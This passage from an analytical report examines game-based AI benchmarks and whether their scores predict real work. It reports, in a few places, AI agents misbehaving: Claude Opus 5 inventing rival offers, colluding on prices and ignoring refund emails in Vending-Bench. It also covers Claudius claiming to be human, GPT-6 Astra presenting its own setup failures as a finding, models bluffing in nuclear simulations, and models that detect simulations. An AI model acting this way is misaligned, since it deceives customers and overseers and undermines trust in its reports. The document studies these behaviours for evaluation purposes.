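With 15 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.52 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the first correlation does, with a p-value of about 0.02. Wang and colleagues examined nine habits, three of which they dropped because the results were inconsistent across seeds, and correcting for nine tests raises that p-value to about 0.2.

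The link between idle cash and low scores is also partly built in, because the score penalizes excess cash. The link was strong on two of the three seeds (−0.74 and −0.60), so it probably isn't due to chance, but it may show little more than that models score worse when they ignore a scoring rule.

Token use had no clear link to performance in FM-Bench. DeepSeek V4 Pro used 194 million tokens per game and Fable 5 used 24 million, but the extra tokens evidently didn't make up for poor management.

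No model learned to bid well. The oracle needs one offer for each player it buys, because it has access to the seller's limit. The typical model needed 30, and Gemini 3.5 Flash needed 73. Fable 5 had the best ratio, at nine, but that figure comes from very few purchases. It made only about nine offers in a solo game, compared with 91 in the shared world. In the solo game that Wang and colleagues show in detail, it made all its offers in the first two seasons. Fable 5 hardly used the transfer market on the solo track, so its success there owed little to skill in that market.

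Claude Opus 4.8 also showed the knowing–doing gap seen in Civilization VI. In year 10 of the shared world, it wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on good players. In year 19, it wrote that the score discounts its cash reserves and that it should spend them on young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion in cash and came 12th.

The notes show that Opus understood the rule, but not why the money went unspent. Rejected bids were very common, and a model whose bids are rejected also ends up with idle cash. The action logs record every offer, so counting Opus's bids after each of those notes would help show whether it never tried its plan or tried and failed.

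Zang found a clearer case of a model that often failed to act. When GPT-5.6 Sol could coach the team and buy players, it took no action at 1.1% of its decision points. When it could also sell players and had to manage the budgets, that share rose to 57.9%, and its average fell from 58.1 league points to 46.8. It also neglected the lineups, which it had handled before. Yet the model came fourth on FM-Bench's solo track, where it also had full control of a club. The two games differ in tools, prompts and memory, and any of these could explain the different results.

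### Notes to a later self

Because of the notebook, FM-Bench also tests how well a model writes notes. A model that plans in year 3 to build a young squad has to record the plan clearly enough to follow it hundreds of stops later, after writing many other notes.

Wang and colleagues compared the wording of each notebook at the end of one season with that of the next. A similarity of 1 means nothing changed, and a score near 0 means a complete rewrite. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91. It kept adding notes and rarely removed any, and its notebook grew to about 200,000 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 and rewrote nearly everything each season. Fable 5 scored 0.39 and kept a short document of 3,000 to 6,000 characters, with a stable plan and updated details.

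Wang and colleagues describe the two extremes as opposite ways to fail. The scores hardly support that, because Sol came fourth with its enormous archive, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with a similarity of 0.31, close to Fable 5's. They also took the ideal similarity, about 0.35, from the same results they then used it to judge. Wording is a crude measure too, since an agent can reword its notebook without changing the plan, or leave the wording alone after the plan has stopped making sense.

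An experiment would be more informative than these comparisons, and Zang ran one in the other football game. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash in two versions of the Claude Code harness that differed only in whether the model kept its earlier conversation. Keeping the conversation made no difference when the model was a coach who only picked the team. As a full manager, the model scored 3.6 fewer league points with the earlier conversation than without it, but the standard error was 2.3, so the difference could be due to chance. These games lasted one season, and the harness described the current state of the club at every decision, so memory may have been of little use.

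FM-Bench's harness also supplies most of the facts at each stop. Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested the models without their notebooks. If removing the notebooks barely lowered the scores, the twenty-year game would be more like 380 separate management problems than one long plan.

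## Slay the Spire, ARC-AGI-3 and StarCraft: interactive tests with fixed goals or opponents

FM-Bench requires 20 years of decisions, yet the best models came close to the top of its scale when their rivals were scripted. Models have also come close to the top in other interactive tests where the goal is fixed and the opposition doesn't improve, including Slay the Spire, a card game with a ladder of difficulty levels, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with hidden rules. They have done less well at StarCraft, at least against the strongest programs that people have written for it.

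### Slay the Spire and its difficulty levels

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game. The player starts with a small, weak deck and fights through three acts, each a branching map of rooms that ends with a boss. After most fights, the player may add one of several cards to the deck. A player who dies starts over with new maps, cards and enemies.

Slay the Spire is generative and longitudinal but not competitive, in the terms used for Civilization. A card that wins the first few fights may be a burden later, because it takes the place of a better card in the player's hand. The last bosses have so much health that the player needs a deck whose damage keeps growing during a fight, and such a deck often looks weak early on.

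Slay the Spire's difficulty levels are called Ascensions, and each one adds a handicap to the earlier ones. The original game has 20 of them above the basic setting, and the sequel, released in March 2026, has ten. At the sequel's highest level, the player must beat two final bosses in a row. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) describes programs trained only for the sequel, which won about 80% of runs at the lowest level and 8% at the highest.

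Epoch AI's SpireClimb, released in October 2026, tests language models on both games. The models play through the ordinary game screen, so they have to click on the right things as well as choose the right cards. A few months earlier, leading models could barely beat the original game, according to *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026). Mantell and Stewart report that by October the best models won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting.

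| Player | Original, easiest | Original, hardest | Sequel, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimate) | – | 85% | about 95% |

GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs at the original's hardest setting, slightly more than Astra, and the other models won almost none. Showing that a gap of three percentage points isn't luck would take about 1,300 runs per model.

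The easiest setting is therefore saturated, about six months after it was a serious challenge. Runs are interactive and take hundreds of decisions, but this didn't keep scores low for long. Scores at the hardest setting can still rise a lot. Some deals of the cards may be unwinnable, which would put the real maximum below 100%, but it can't be far below. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program that taught itself the original game by playing 13.8 million games on a desktop computer. The program won 90 of 100 runs at the hardest setting with one of the characters.

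The original game is nearly a decade old, and models' training data includes a great deal of writing about it. Epoch AI added the sequel to check how much this helps. Astra scored higher on the sequel, but this doesn't settle the question because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. A comparison with top human players gives a rough answer. From the original to the sequel, their odds of winning rose by a factor of about 3.4 (from 85:15 to 95:5), and Astra's rose by a factor of 2.6. If Astra had depended mainly on memorized advice, its odds should have improved much less than the human players' odds, or fallen. However, the human figures are estimates, and people had had less time to learn the sequel.

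Specialized programs have also gone further in the sequel. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of six characters. The networks won 62–77% of runs at the highest difficulty level, or 68–80% when they could also search ahead in the hardest fights. Players who upload their runs to a community site win 11–20% of runs at that level.

An average human score is a poor reference point here. Across all players, the developer reports a win rate of 16% at the lowest level, close to that last figure for the highest level. The rates are similar because beginners play the lowest level, while most people who play the highest have already won many times.

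### Ten games with and without strategy notes

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, used the sequel to Slay the Spire to study memory. Many harnesses keep adding to one long record of the game, which the model rereads at every decision. Their harness instead builds a new prompt for each decision from separate parts, such as the current position, the relevant rules and stored strategy notes. Each strategy note has a trigger, so advice about bosses appears only when the model faces a boss. Because the parts are separate, researchers can remove one and see what changes.

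With Gemini 3.1 Pro at the lowest level, the plainest version won three of ten games, a version with a fuller prompt but no notes won four, and three versions with strategy notes won six each.

Ten games per version are weak evidence that the notes helped. If the notes made no difference, a gap at least as large as three wins against six would still occur more than a third of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The 95% interval for the win rate of the version that won six games is 31% to 83%. Cheng and colleagues would have needed about 40 games per version to reliably detect a true rise from 30% to 60%. The version with three wins also lacked the fuller prompt, and the gap is only two games when the versions differ only in the notes, which is the fairest comparison.

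Luck plays a large part in each of those games. Chen, Yu and colleagues took 241 positions from which AlphaDefect had lost to the final bosses, redrew the random events and let it play on in the same way. It won from 98 of them, or 41%.

The same study provides better evidence that the harness matters. Cheng and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro for five games in each of two other public harnesses, both of which keep a growing record. It lost all ten games, compared with six wins in ten with notes, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). This doesn't show that growing records caused the losses, because the harnesses differed in many other ways, and one of them often sent the game invalid commands.

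People wrote the first set of notes, so the six wins in ten partly reflect human understanding of the game. When Cheng and colleagues gave a fixed set of notes and game summaries to two weaker models, one got further on average, the other did worse, and neither won.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, nobody can supply such advice in advance. It is a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that each game has several levels and the player isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions, watch what changes, guess what counts as success and apply what it has learned to the next level.

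The score depends on whether a model finishes and on how many actions it takes compared with people, so a model that solves a level by trying everything gets little credit. The test therefore partly measures skill at experimenting, since a good player chooses the action that reveals the most about the rules.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. It used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard harness, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

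Its predecessor had come within a fraction of a point of the maximum in September, six months after the launch. Humanity's Last Exam, a plain list of questions, has lasted much longer, probably because all the games in ARC-AGI-3 require the same skill. A model that can infer unfamiliar rules from a few experiments and remember them can do so in most of the games, including ones it has never seen. A single new ability like that isn't enough to master an exam in a hundred specialties.

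GPT-6 Astra, the September model, worked by keeping compact notes on each game. In one game, it wrote down the lengths of several moving parts and which control changed which part, then planned with those notes instead of the picture. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the ability impressive but says the key question is how robust it is, which nobody knows. A perfect score on puzzles that people can solve doesn't show how robust the ability is.

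### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). The standard run used the maximum reasoning setting (EconoTimes, 2026), so a low setting doesn't explain the lower score.

Memory is the more likely cause. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of two settings on the older GPT-5.6. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available on later turns. The other turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can continue. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the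 two settings on.

Constantin's title goes too far. A harness that preserves reasoning still needs a model that reasons well, and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score shows that it could solve the games when it could remember what it had worked out. Its 62.7% score measures the narrower ability to play well when it must decide what to write down and loses the rest. Both abilities are real, and a company choosing a model would care most about the score in the harness it plans to use.

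Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points in the standard harness, which is the same for every model. But a shared harness can still favor one company's models. If one company trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and another trains its models to keep notes, a harness that preserves only notes favors the second company. Running several companies' models in that harness and in one that preserves reasoning would show whether the ranking changes.

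The gap between the two harnesses shrank from 37 points with GPT-6 Astra to 30 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted score was already at the maximum, so any improvement in the standard score had to narrow the gap. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that the harness is starting to matter less.

### Writing a program to play StarCraft

StarCraft: Brood War is a 1998 war game in which both players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Unlike the other games, it has a collection of strong computer players, or bots, that people have written and anyone can use as opponents.

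In StarSkirmish, a language model has one hour to write a C++ bot that plays for it, starting from a skeleton that only gathers minerals. In that time the model can play practice games, read reports on them and revise its code. When time runs out, the harness collects whatever is in the folder.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tested nine models in October. Each model wrote five bots, and each bot played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, three of which were simple demonstration bots. The score is the percentage of games won. GPT-6 Astra came first, and GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of the cost. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores of 37 to 39.

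Astra won only 7% of its games against the three strongest bots (Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain), or about 19 of 270. McPheeters sees no sign of saturation, and models could still score much higher against the fixed roster. A model that beat the other ten opponents every time but only matched Astra against the top three would score about 78.

Some of that room for improvement comes from the one-hour limit, since the people who wrote the best bots had far longer. McPheeters plans versions with more time. A model might do much better in a day than in an hour, so 7% isn't a measure of the best that language models can do at writing StarCraft bots.

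The highest-scoring models mostly practiced more against strong opponents, and began doing so while their bots were still losing to those opponents. This resembles good experimental habits in ARC-AGI-3, but nine models are too few to show that the practice caused the results. Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practicing almost entirely against weaker bots. McPheeters could test whether practicing against strong opponents helps by telling some models to start with the strongest ones.

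Testing only one bot per model would also have been misleading, because the best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five bots were 18 points apart, far more than the gaps between the models in third, fourth and fifth place.

The first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) used Elo ratings and a single neutral harness, and found Astra and Opus 5.5 practically level. The second, published less than three weeks later, ran each model in its own company's harness at the highest available reasoning setting, and Astra was well ahead. The scoring also changed, so it is impossible to tell which change made the difference.

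### Playing StarCraft in real time

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models play StarCraft against each other. The 171 matches equal one for each pair among 19 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Astra at its highest listed setting won all 18 of its games. But no model played above a beginner's level, and Swerdlow thinks a human beginner using one simple early attack would have beaten them all.

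Part of the difficulty was that the game doesn't wait while a model thinks. Some models sent a single worker into the enemy base early on, and their opponents spent dozens of seconds considering how to respond while their own bases stood idle. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 produced more than 11,000 tokens of reasoning but only six batches of commands, and it never built a fighting unit. Models writing a StarSkirmish bot can think before the match, and the finished program reacts at once.

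Coordination failed too. OpenAI's models often split the work among helper agents, with one running the economy and others building and leading the army. The helpers rarely communicated, so the one leading the army sent each new unit to attack alone while others were planning a larger force. When Swerdlow helped direct them, they planned their attacks much better.

Swerdlow suggests that overthinking may explain why some models did better at lower reasoning settings, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 of 18 games at the medium setting and 11 at the highest, a difference that luck easily explains, and Astra did best at its highest setting.

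The top score on Brood War Bench is already 100%, but the models still play poorly by human standards. Slow reactions may be to blame rather than bad strategy, since a model with sound plans would still lose if it took half a minute to act on each one.

### Does practice help?

Slay the Spire players usually lose many runs before they win one, and much of their skill comes from what they learn in those defeats. Most benchmarks can't measure this kind of learning because they start the model afresh each time. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure it, using Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose this game because it is obscure, so a model is unlikely to know good strategies from its training data, and because it consists almost entirely of cards with text.

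A model now plays the same opening section ten times and can write notes for itself. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two games. The model is told this in advance, so it can use the first eight games to experiment.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that three leading models showed no improvement even over 30 games. Players choose a new deck before each game, and the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst, but the models experimented little and mostly kept to a few types.

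They also mishandled fatigue, the game's main danger, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and can play for about 15 rounds, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 per round and played fewer than eight rounds. With a written strategy guide, they achieved only two to three and a half more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

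To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI began to compare a model's score after eight practice games with its score when it plays only two games without practice. In July, the differences were zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

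Those gains are real progress, but a change in the harness can shift scores by nearly as much. When the harness condensed the models' history sooner, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower. An outside audit also argued that the harness limits the models' performance, for example by letting their notes fill with irrelevant stories. Epoch AI declined to force the models to tidy their notes because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure.

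GPT-6 Astra's score jumped because it found how to exploit one card that bypasses much of the game's planning. Earlier models had used the card, but less fully. Epoch AI banned the card in September. Even without it, leading models now score above the median person on average and sometimes match the best.

Spotting that card was arguably the best learning in the experiment, but under the ban it no longer counts toward the score. Epoch AI banned the card so that the test would measure broad skill rather than whether a model finds one trick. The ban also makes the comparison with people less exact, because the best human player, who reached all 21 objectives, had used the card too.

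### When a ladder runs out

Difficulty levels and fixed opponents give scores a fixed reference point. Winning 17% of runs at Slay the Spire's hardest setting means the same thing whichever other models Epoch AI tests. McPheeters gives this as one reason for dropping Elo. Another is that a new model's bots can play the fixed roster without anyone rerunning the older models. Ratings based on games between models have no fixed ceiling, as Google argues for Game Arena, but Astra's 18 wins in Brood War Bench show that beating other models is weak evidence of absolute skill.

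Slay the Spire 2, however, is unfinished and its developer keeps changing it, so an evaluator who wants comparable scores has to keep an old copy of the game. A program named Spire Mentor won 14.0% of runs at the highest level in its author's tests and 8.8% when other researchers ran it in their own setup. One difference between the setups was that the author's version of the game still gave the player a reward between the two final bosses.

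Each level also stops being useful once models score near the maximum. Astra scored 98% at the easiest setting, so a better model could gain only two points there. Evaluators can keep such a level useful for longer by requiring winning streaks, much as Humanity's First Exam requires repeated correct answers. Random events limit this method, because even a perfect player may eventually get an unwinnable run.

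The usual remedy is to move to a harder level or a longer game. SpireClimb has harder levels that are still unused, the sequel's developer has added a mode beyond the tenth Ascension, and EBR-bench could use more of its campaign, which lasts 20 to 25 days, than the first five. Scores on the old and new levels can't be compared directly, so some models have to play both. Models that win nearly every run on the old level and almost none on the new one don't help link the two, which is a reason to use the levels in between.

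New opponents are easy to add to StarSkirmish because the bots that models write are ordinary programs, which will still run after a company has withdrawn the model that wrote them. If a future model's bot beats Stardust, McPheeters can add that bot to the roster of opponents for later models.

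## Whether success in a game predicts success elsewhere

Few people need a model to write a StarCraft bot, so a game score is useful to most people only if it predicts how well the model will do their own work. There is little evidence that game scores do predict this, or that scores on static question sets don't, though designers of interactive tests often assume both.

### Long documents and agent tasks

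*Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) directly compared question sets with agent tasks. Ten models from 2025 attempted 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks, covering web search, coding, tool use and reasoning over long documents, all in one harness called General AgentBench. The same models also took three static tests, LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR, which give a model a long text all at once to work from.

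Li and colleagues conclude that static scores correlate only weakly with agent performance, apart from a moderate link between MRCR and the reasoning tasks. Their published scores also allow a simpler calculation, the ordinary correlation between each static test and a model's average on the agent tasks:

| Static test | Correlation with agent average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 0.42 | −0.3 to 0.8 |
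| HELMET | 0.70 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| MRCR | 0.16 | −0.5 to 0.7 |
| Average of the three | 0.46 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

Ten models are too few to conclude that the link is weak. The interval for the correlation with the three-test average runs from no relation to a very strong one. HELMET looks like a useful predictor, but it has the highest correlation of the three tests, which may be partly chance. Its correlation also drops to 0.58 without GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest model.

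The method may also have made the link look weaker than it is. Li and colleagues correlated the "absolute performance differences" between pairs of models. If "absolute" means that they dropped the plus and minus signs, the calculation ignores which model was ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20.0 points on the static tests and lost to it by 12.9 on the agent tasks. Without the signs, that reversal looks like agreement, because both gaps are large. On the same averages, the correlation is 0.46 with the signs and 0.02 without them. In 30 of the 45 pairs, the model with the higher static average also scored higher on the agent tasks.

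Scores on one agent test don't always predict scores on another, either. Across the ten models, the two web-search benchmarks have a correlation of 0.91. One of them, WebVoyager, has a correlation of only 0.20 with Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. GPT-5 came first on both search benchmarks and last on MCP-Bench, which tests the use of many tools. Whether one test predicts another may depend more on how similar they are than on whether they are interactive.

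Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives a better reason for caution, because it suggests that a score may not carry over even to the same task when the model's surroundings change. They gave models the same tasks once with only the tools for that kind of task and once with the tools for every kind. Most models scored 10% to 30% lower with all the tools available. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60% of its score on the reasoning tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost nothing on average.

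### One ability or many

Many researchers expect a model that does well on one test to do well on others, because benchmark scores tend to correlate across models. On this view, a single general factor explains much of the variation between models, as general intelligence is supposed to do in people.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, rests on a similar idea. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

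Score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the formula fits well, a model's C predicts its score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on.

How well a game score predicts scores on other tests depends on which models are compared. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and a part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then G/(G + S), where G is the variance of general ability among the models and S is the variance of the specific part. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the specific part 5, the correlation is 100/125, or 0.80. Among the best current models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, which would lower the correlation between the same two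 tests to 4/29, or 0.14.

A general factor can exist and still be of little help in choosing between two leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The near-zero correlation between chess and poker results in Game Arena also comes from models of about the same date. Adding models from 2023 would probably raise the correlation, since they would lose at both games.

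Even the overall order at the top can depend on small changes. In Lee's comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 164 and Astra scored 166. By late October, Mantell and Stewart reported a score of 166 for Fable 5.1.

### Claude runs a shop

Vending-Bench has an unusually close real-world counterpart. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with Andon Labs in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, found products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people delivered the products and stocked them.

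In the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Claudius handed out discounts and free items, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

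Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, so Cash shared many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

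Newer models do better in both the simulation and the shop, but this is weak evidence that success in one predicts success in the other. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. To find out, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools.

The agents also failed differently in the simulation and in the real shop. In the first version of Vending-Bench, models lost track of deliveries and fell into meltdown loops. In the real shop, the agents' main weakness was that customers could easily persuade them. One employee convinced Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Another proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to accept until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such deals. When someone reported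 shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

In later Vending-Bench results, Claude Opus 5 invented rival offers, colluded on prices and ignored refund emails, which is almost the opposite of Claudius giving money away. These were different models, but the settings also rewarded different behavior. In the simulation, the instructions made the bank balance the only goal, and unhappy customers appeared only as emails. The customers of Claudius's shop were Anthropic's own employees, many of whom were trying to trick it for fun. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems, because Claudius made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

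A good balance in Vending-Bench doesn't show that a model can resist a determined customer. Andon Labs based the second version's harsher rules on problems that had first appeared in real shops.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on its employees' work, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Reviewers judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led six models on 11 tasks, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

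A score of 65% is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix what the model got wrong. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about 1.3% of the time. Requirements also differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined work, such as coding, than at work requiring judgment.

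In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Astra had experimented very well in ARC-AGI-3, but a wrong guess about the rules of those games usually leads to a visible failure, while nothing in the pilot experiment showed that its conclusion was wrong.

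In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a trial with newer models. None of the six met Epoch AI's employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index may still rank the models correctly, but the result shows that first place on it doesn't mean a model is good enough to do a job unsupervised.

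A large lead in a game may not mean a large lead in general usefulness. Astra earned nearly three times as much as Fable 5.1 on the solo track of Vending-Bench, but the two models tied at 65% on Epoch AI's tasks in the October results. The capabilities index, which put them only two points apart, was a better guide to their performance on those tasks. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the two could have reached 65% by meeting different requirements.

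The Remote Labor Index provides another comparison, using freelance work. It tests whether models can complete paid online projects from start to finish, such as architectural drawings, videos and web applications. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the freelance projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The same three models had competed in five Vending-Bench Arena games, where Fable 5 finished last. Fable 5 also came first on both tracks of FM-Bench, so only one of the two business games favored the model that did best at freelance work. With only three models, a test that ranked them at random would put the best freelancer last a third of the time.

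### Nuclear crises and open-ended wargames

Few employers would choose a model based on its performance in a game, and they can usually test it on the job first. Governments can't test a model in a real military crisis, so it matters more to them whether its behavior in a game predicts how it would behave in one.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. He reports that the models signaled intentions they didn't follow, reasoned about what their opponents believed, and never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Payne treats this conduct as evidence of how models reason under uncertainty, in nuclear crises and elsewhere.

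Payne's argument holds even if the simulation is unrealistic. A model that works out what its opponent expects and exploits that expectation shows that it can reason this way, just as a sound chess combination shows that a player can calculate. A multiple-choice question about deterrence would show much less, because a model could answer it from memory.

A model that looks strategic in a simulated nuclear crisis may be weighing its options, or it may be continuing the kind of story found in histories and thrillers, where leaders bluff, threaten and rarely back down. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the choices and payoffs the same and changing the story, for example to a dispute between two shipping companies. If the model's choices stayed the same, they would depend on the structure of the problem, but if it became conciliatory in the shipping dispute, it was probably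 imitating stories about nuclear crises.

Researchers also need a control to find out why a model never withdraws. It might misjudge the risks, or the rules and prompts might make withdrawal look like defeat. Testing the model in a version of the crisis where withdrawing is clearly the best move would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would learn more about a model's reasoning from three or four such variations, each run many times, than from a longer version of the original crisis.

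In an open-ended wargame, players can propose almost any action, and an umpire decides what happens next. Matlin (2026) argues that such games can expose a model's failures but can't certify that it is safe.

One reckless launch in a game shows that a model can act recklessly in that situation, but many calm games don't show that it will handle the next crisis well. If a model has no failures in n independent games, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 games without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%, which is far too high for decisions about nuclear weapons. This limit applies only to crises like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way in real ones. Some models can detect that they are in a simulation, so they may behave differently in reality.

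Matlin's conclusion is right for military crises, but not all simulations have this limitation. Aviation authorities accept training in flight simulators because engineers have compared the simulators with real aircraft. Nobody can validate a nuclear wargame that way, since there have been few nuclear crises and no language model has managed one.

A model can appear to fail in a wargame because of the umpire or the prompt. The umpire may misread a harmless order, or the prompt may push the model toward aggression, as the prompts in the Diplomacy benchmark did. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate, and it becomes convincing when it recurs under different umpires and prompts.

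Payne and Matlin can both be right, because a wargame can show that a model is able to deceive an opponent without showing how often it would do so in a real crisis. Their claims would conflict only if someone used Payne's results to predict a model's conduct in office, or trusted a model in office because it had shown restraint in a wargame.

### Ranking models and finding failures

These disputes mix two questions that can have different answers for the same game: whether its scores rank models correctly for other tasks, and whether it reveals failures that other tests miss.

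Researchers need scores from many models on both the game and the other task to test whether models that rank higher on one also rank higher on the other. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. The models should be close in ability, because including old, weak models makes almost any test look predictive.

Both scores also have to be reliable. Random error multiplies the true correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning how strongly each test's scores correlate with its scores when repeated. Results on one FM-Bench seed had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average of the other two. If that is roughly the reliability of a single game, and the work task has a reliability of 0.8, a perfect correlation would be observed as about 0.71.

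Adding a game score should also improve predictions made from cheaper information. Researchers could first predict work performance from the Epoch Capabilities Index, then check whether adding the game score improves the predictions for models they didn't use to fit them. If it doesn't, a company choosing a model doesn't need to pay for the games.

Using a game to find failures takes fewer models than testing whether game success predicts success elsewhere, but it takes many more runs. Researchers must also look for the same behavior outside the game. In Civilization VI, models planned to check their rivals' progress but later failed to do so. A similar workplace test could have an agent promise to check a supplier's delivery dates every week while it handles a stream of urgent requests. Researchers could count the missed checks, then ask the same agents directly whether the dates needed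 checking. If the agents answered correctly but missed checks both in the game and at work, the game would have revealed a failure that questions alone don't.

In July, Mantell and Stewart presented EBR-bench as evidence that AI struggles to learn from experience, but all of that experience came from one board game, Earthborne Rangers. In another such test, researchers could give the same models an unfamiliar office task ten times, with notes carried over between attempts, and include a control group that starts afresh each time. If the models that gain nothing from practice in the game also gain nothing from practice on the office task, the weakness is probably general, but if they improve on the office task, the July result is probably specific to the game.
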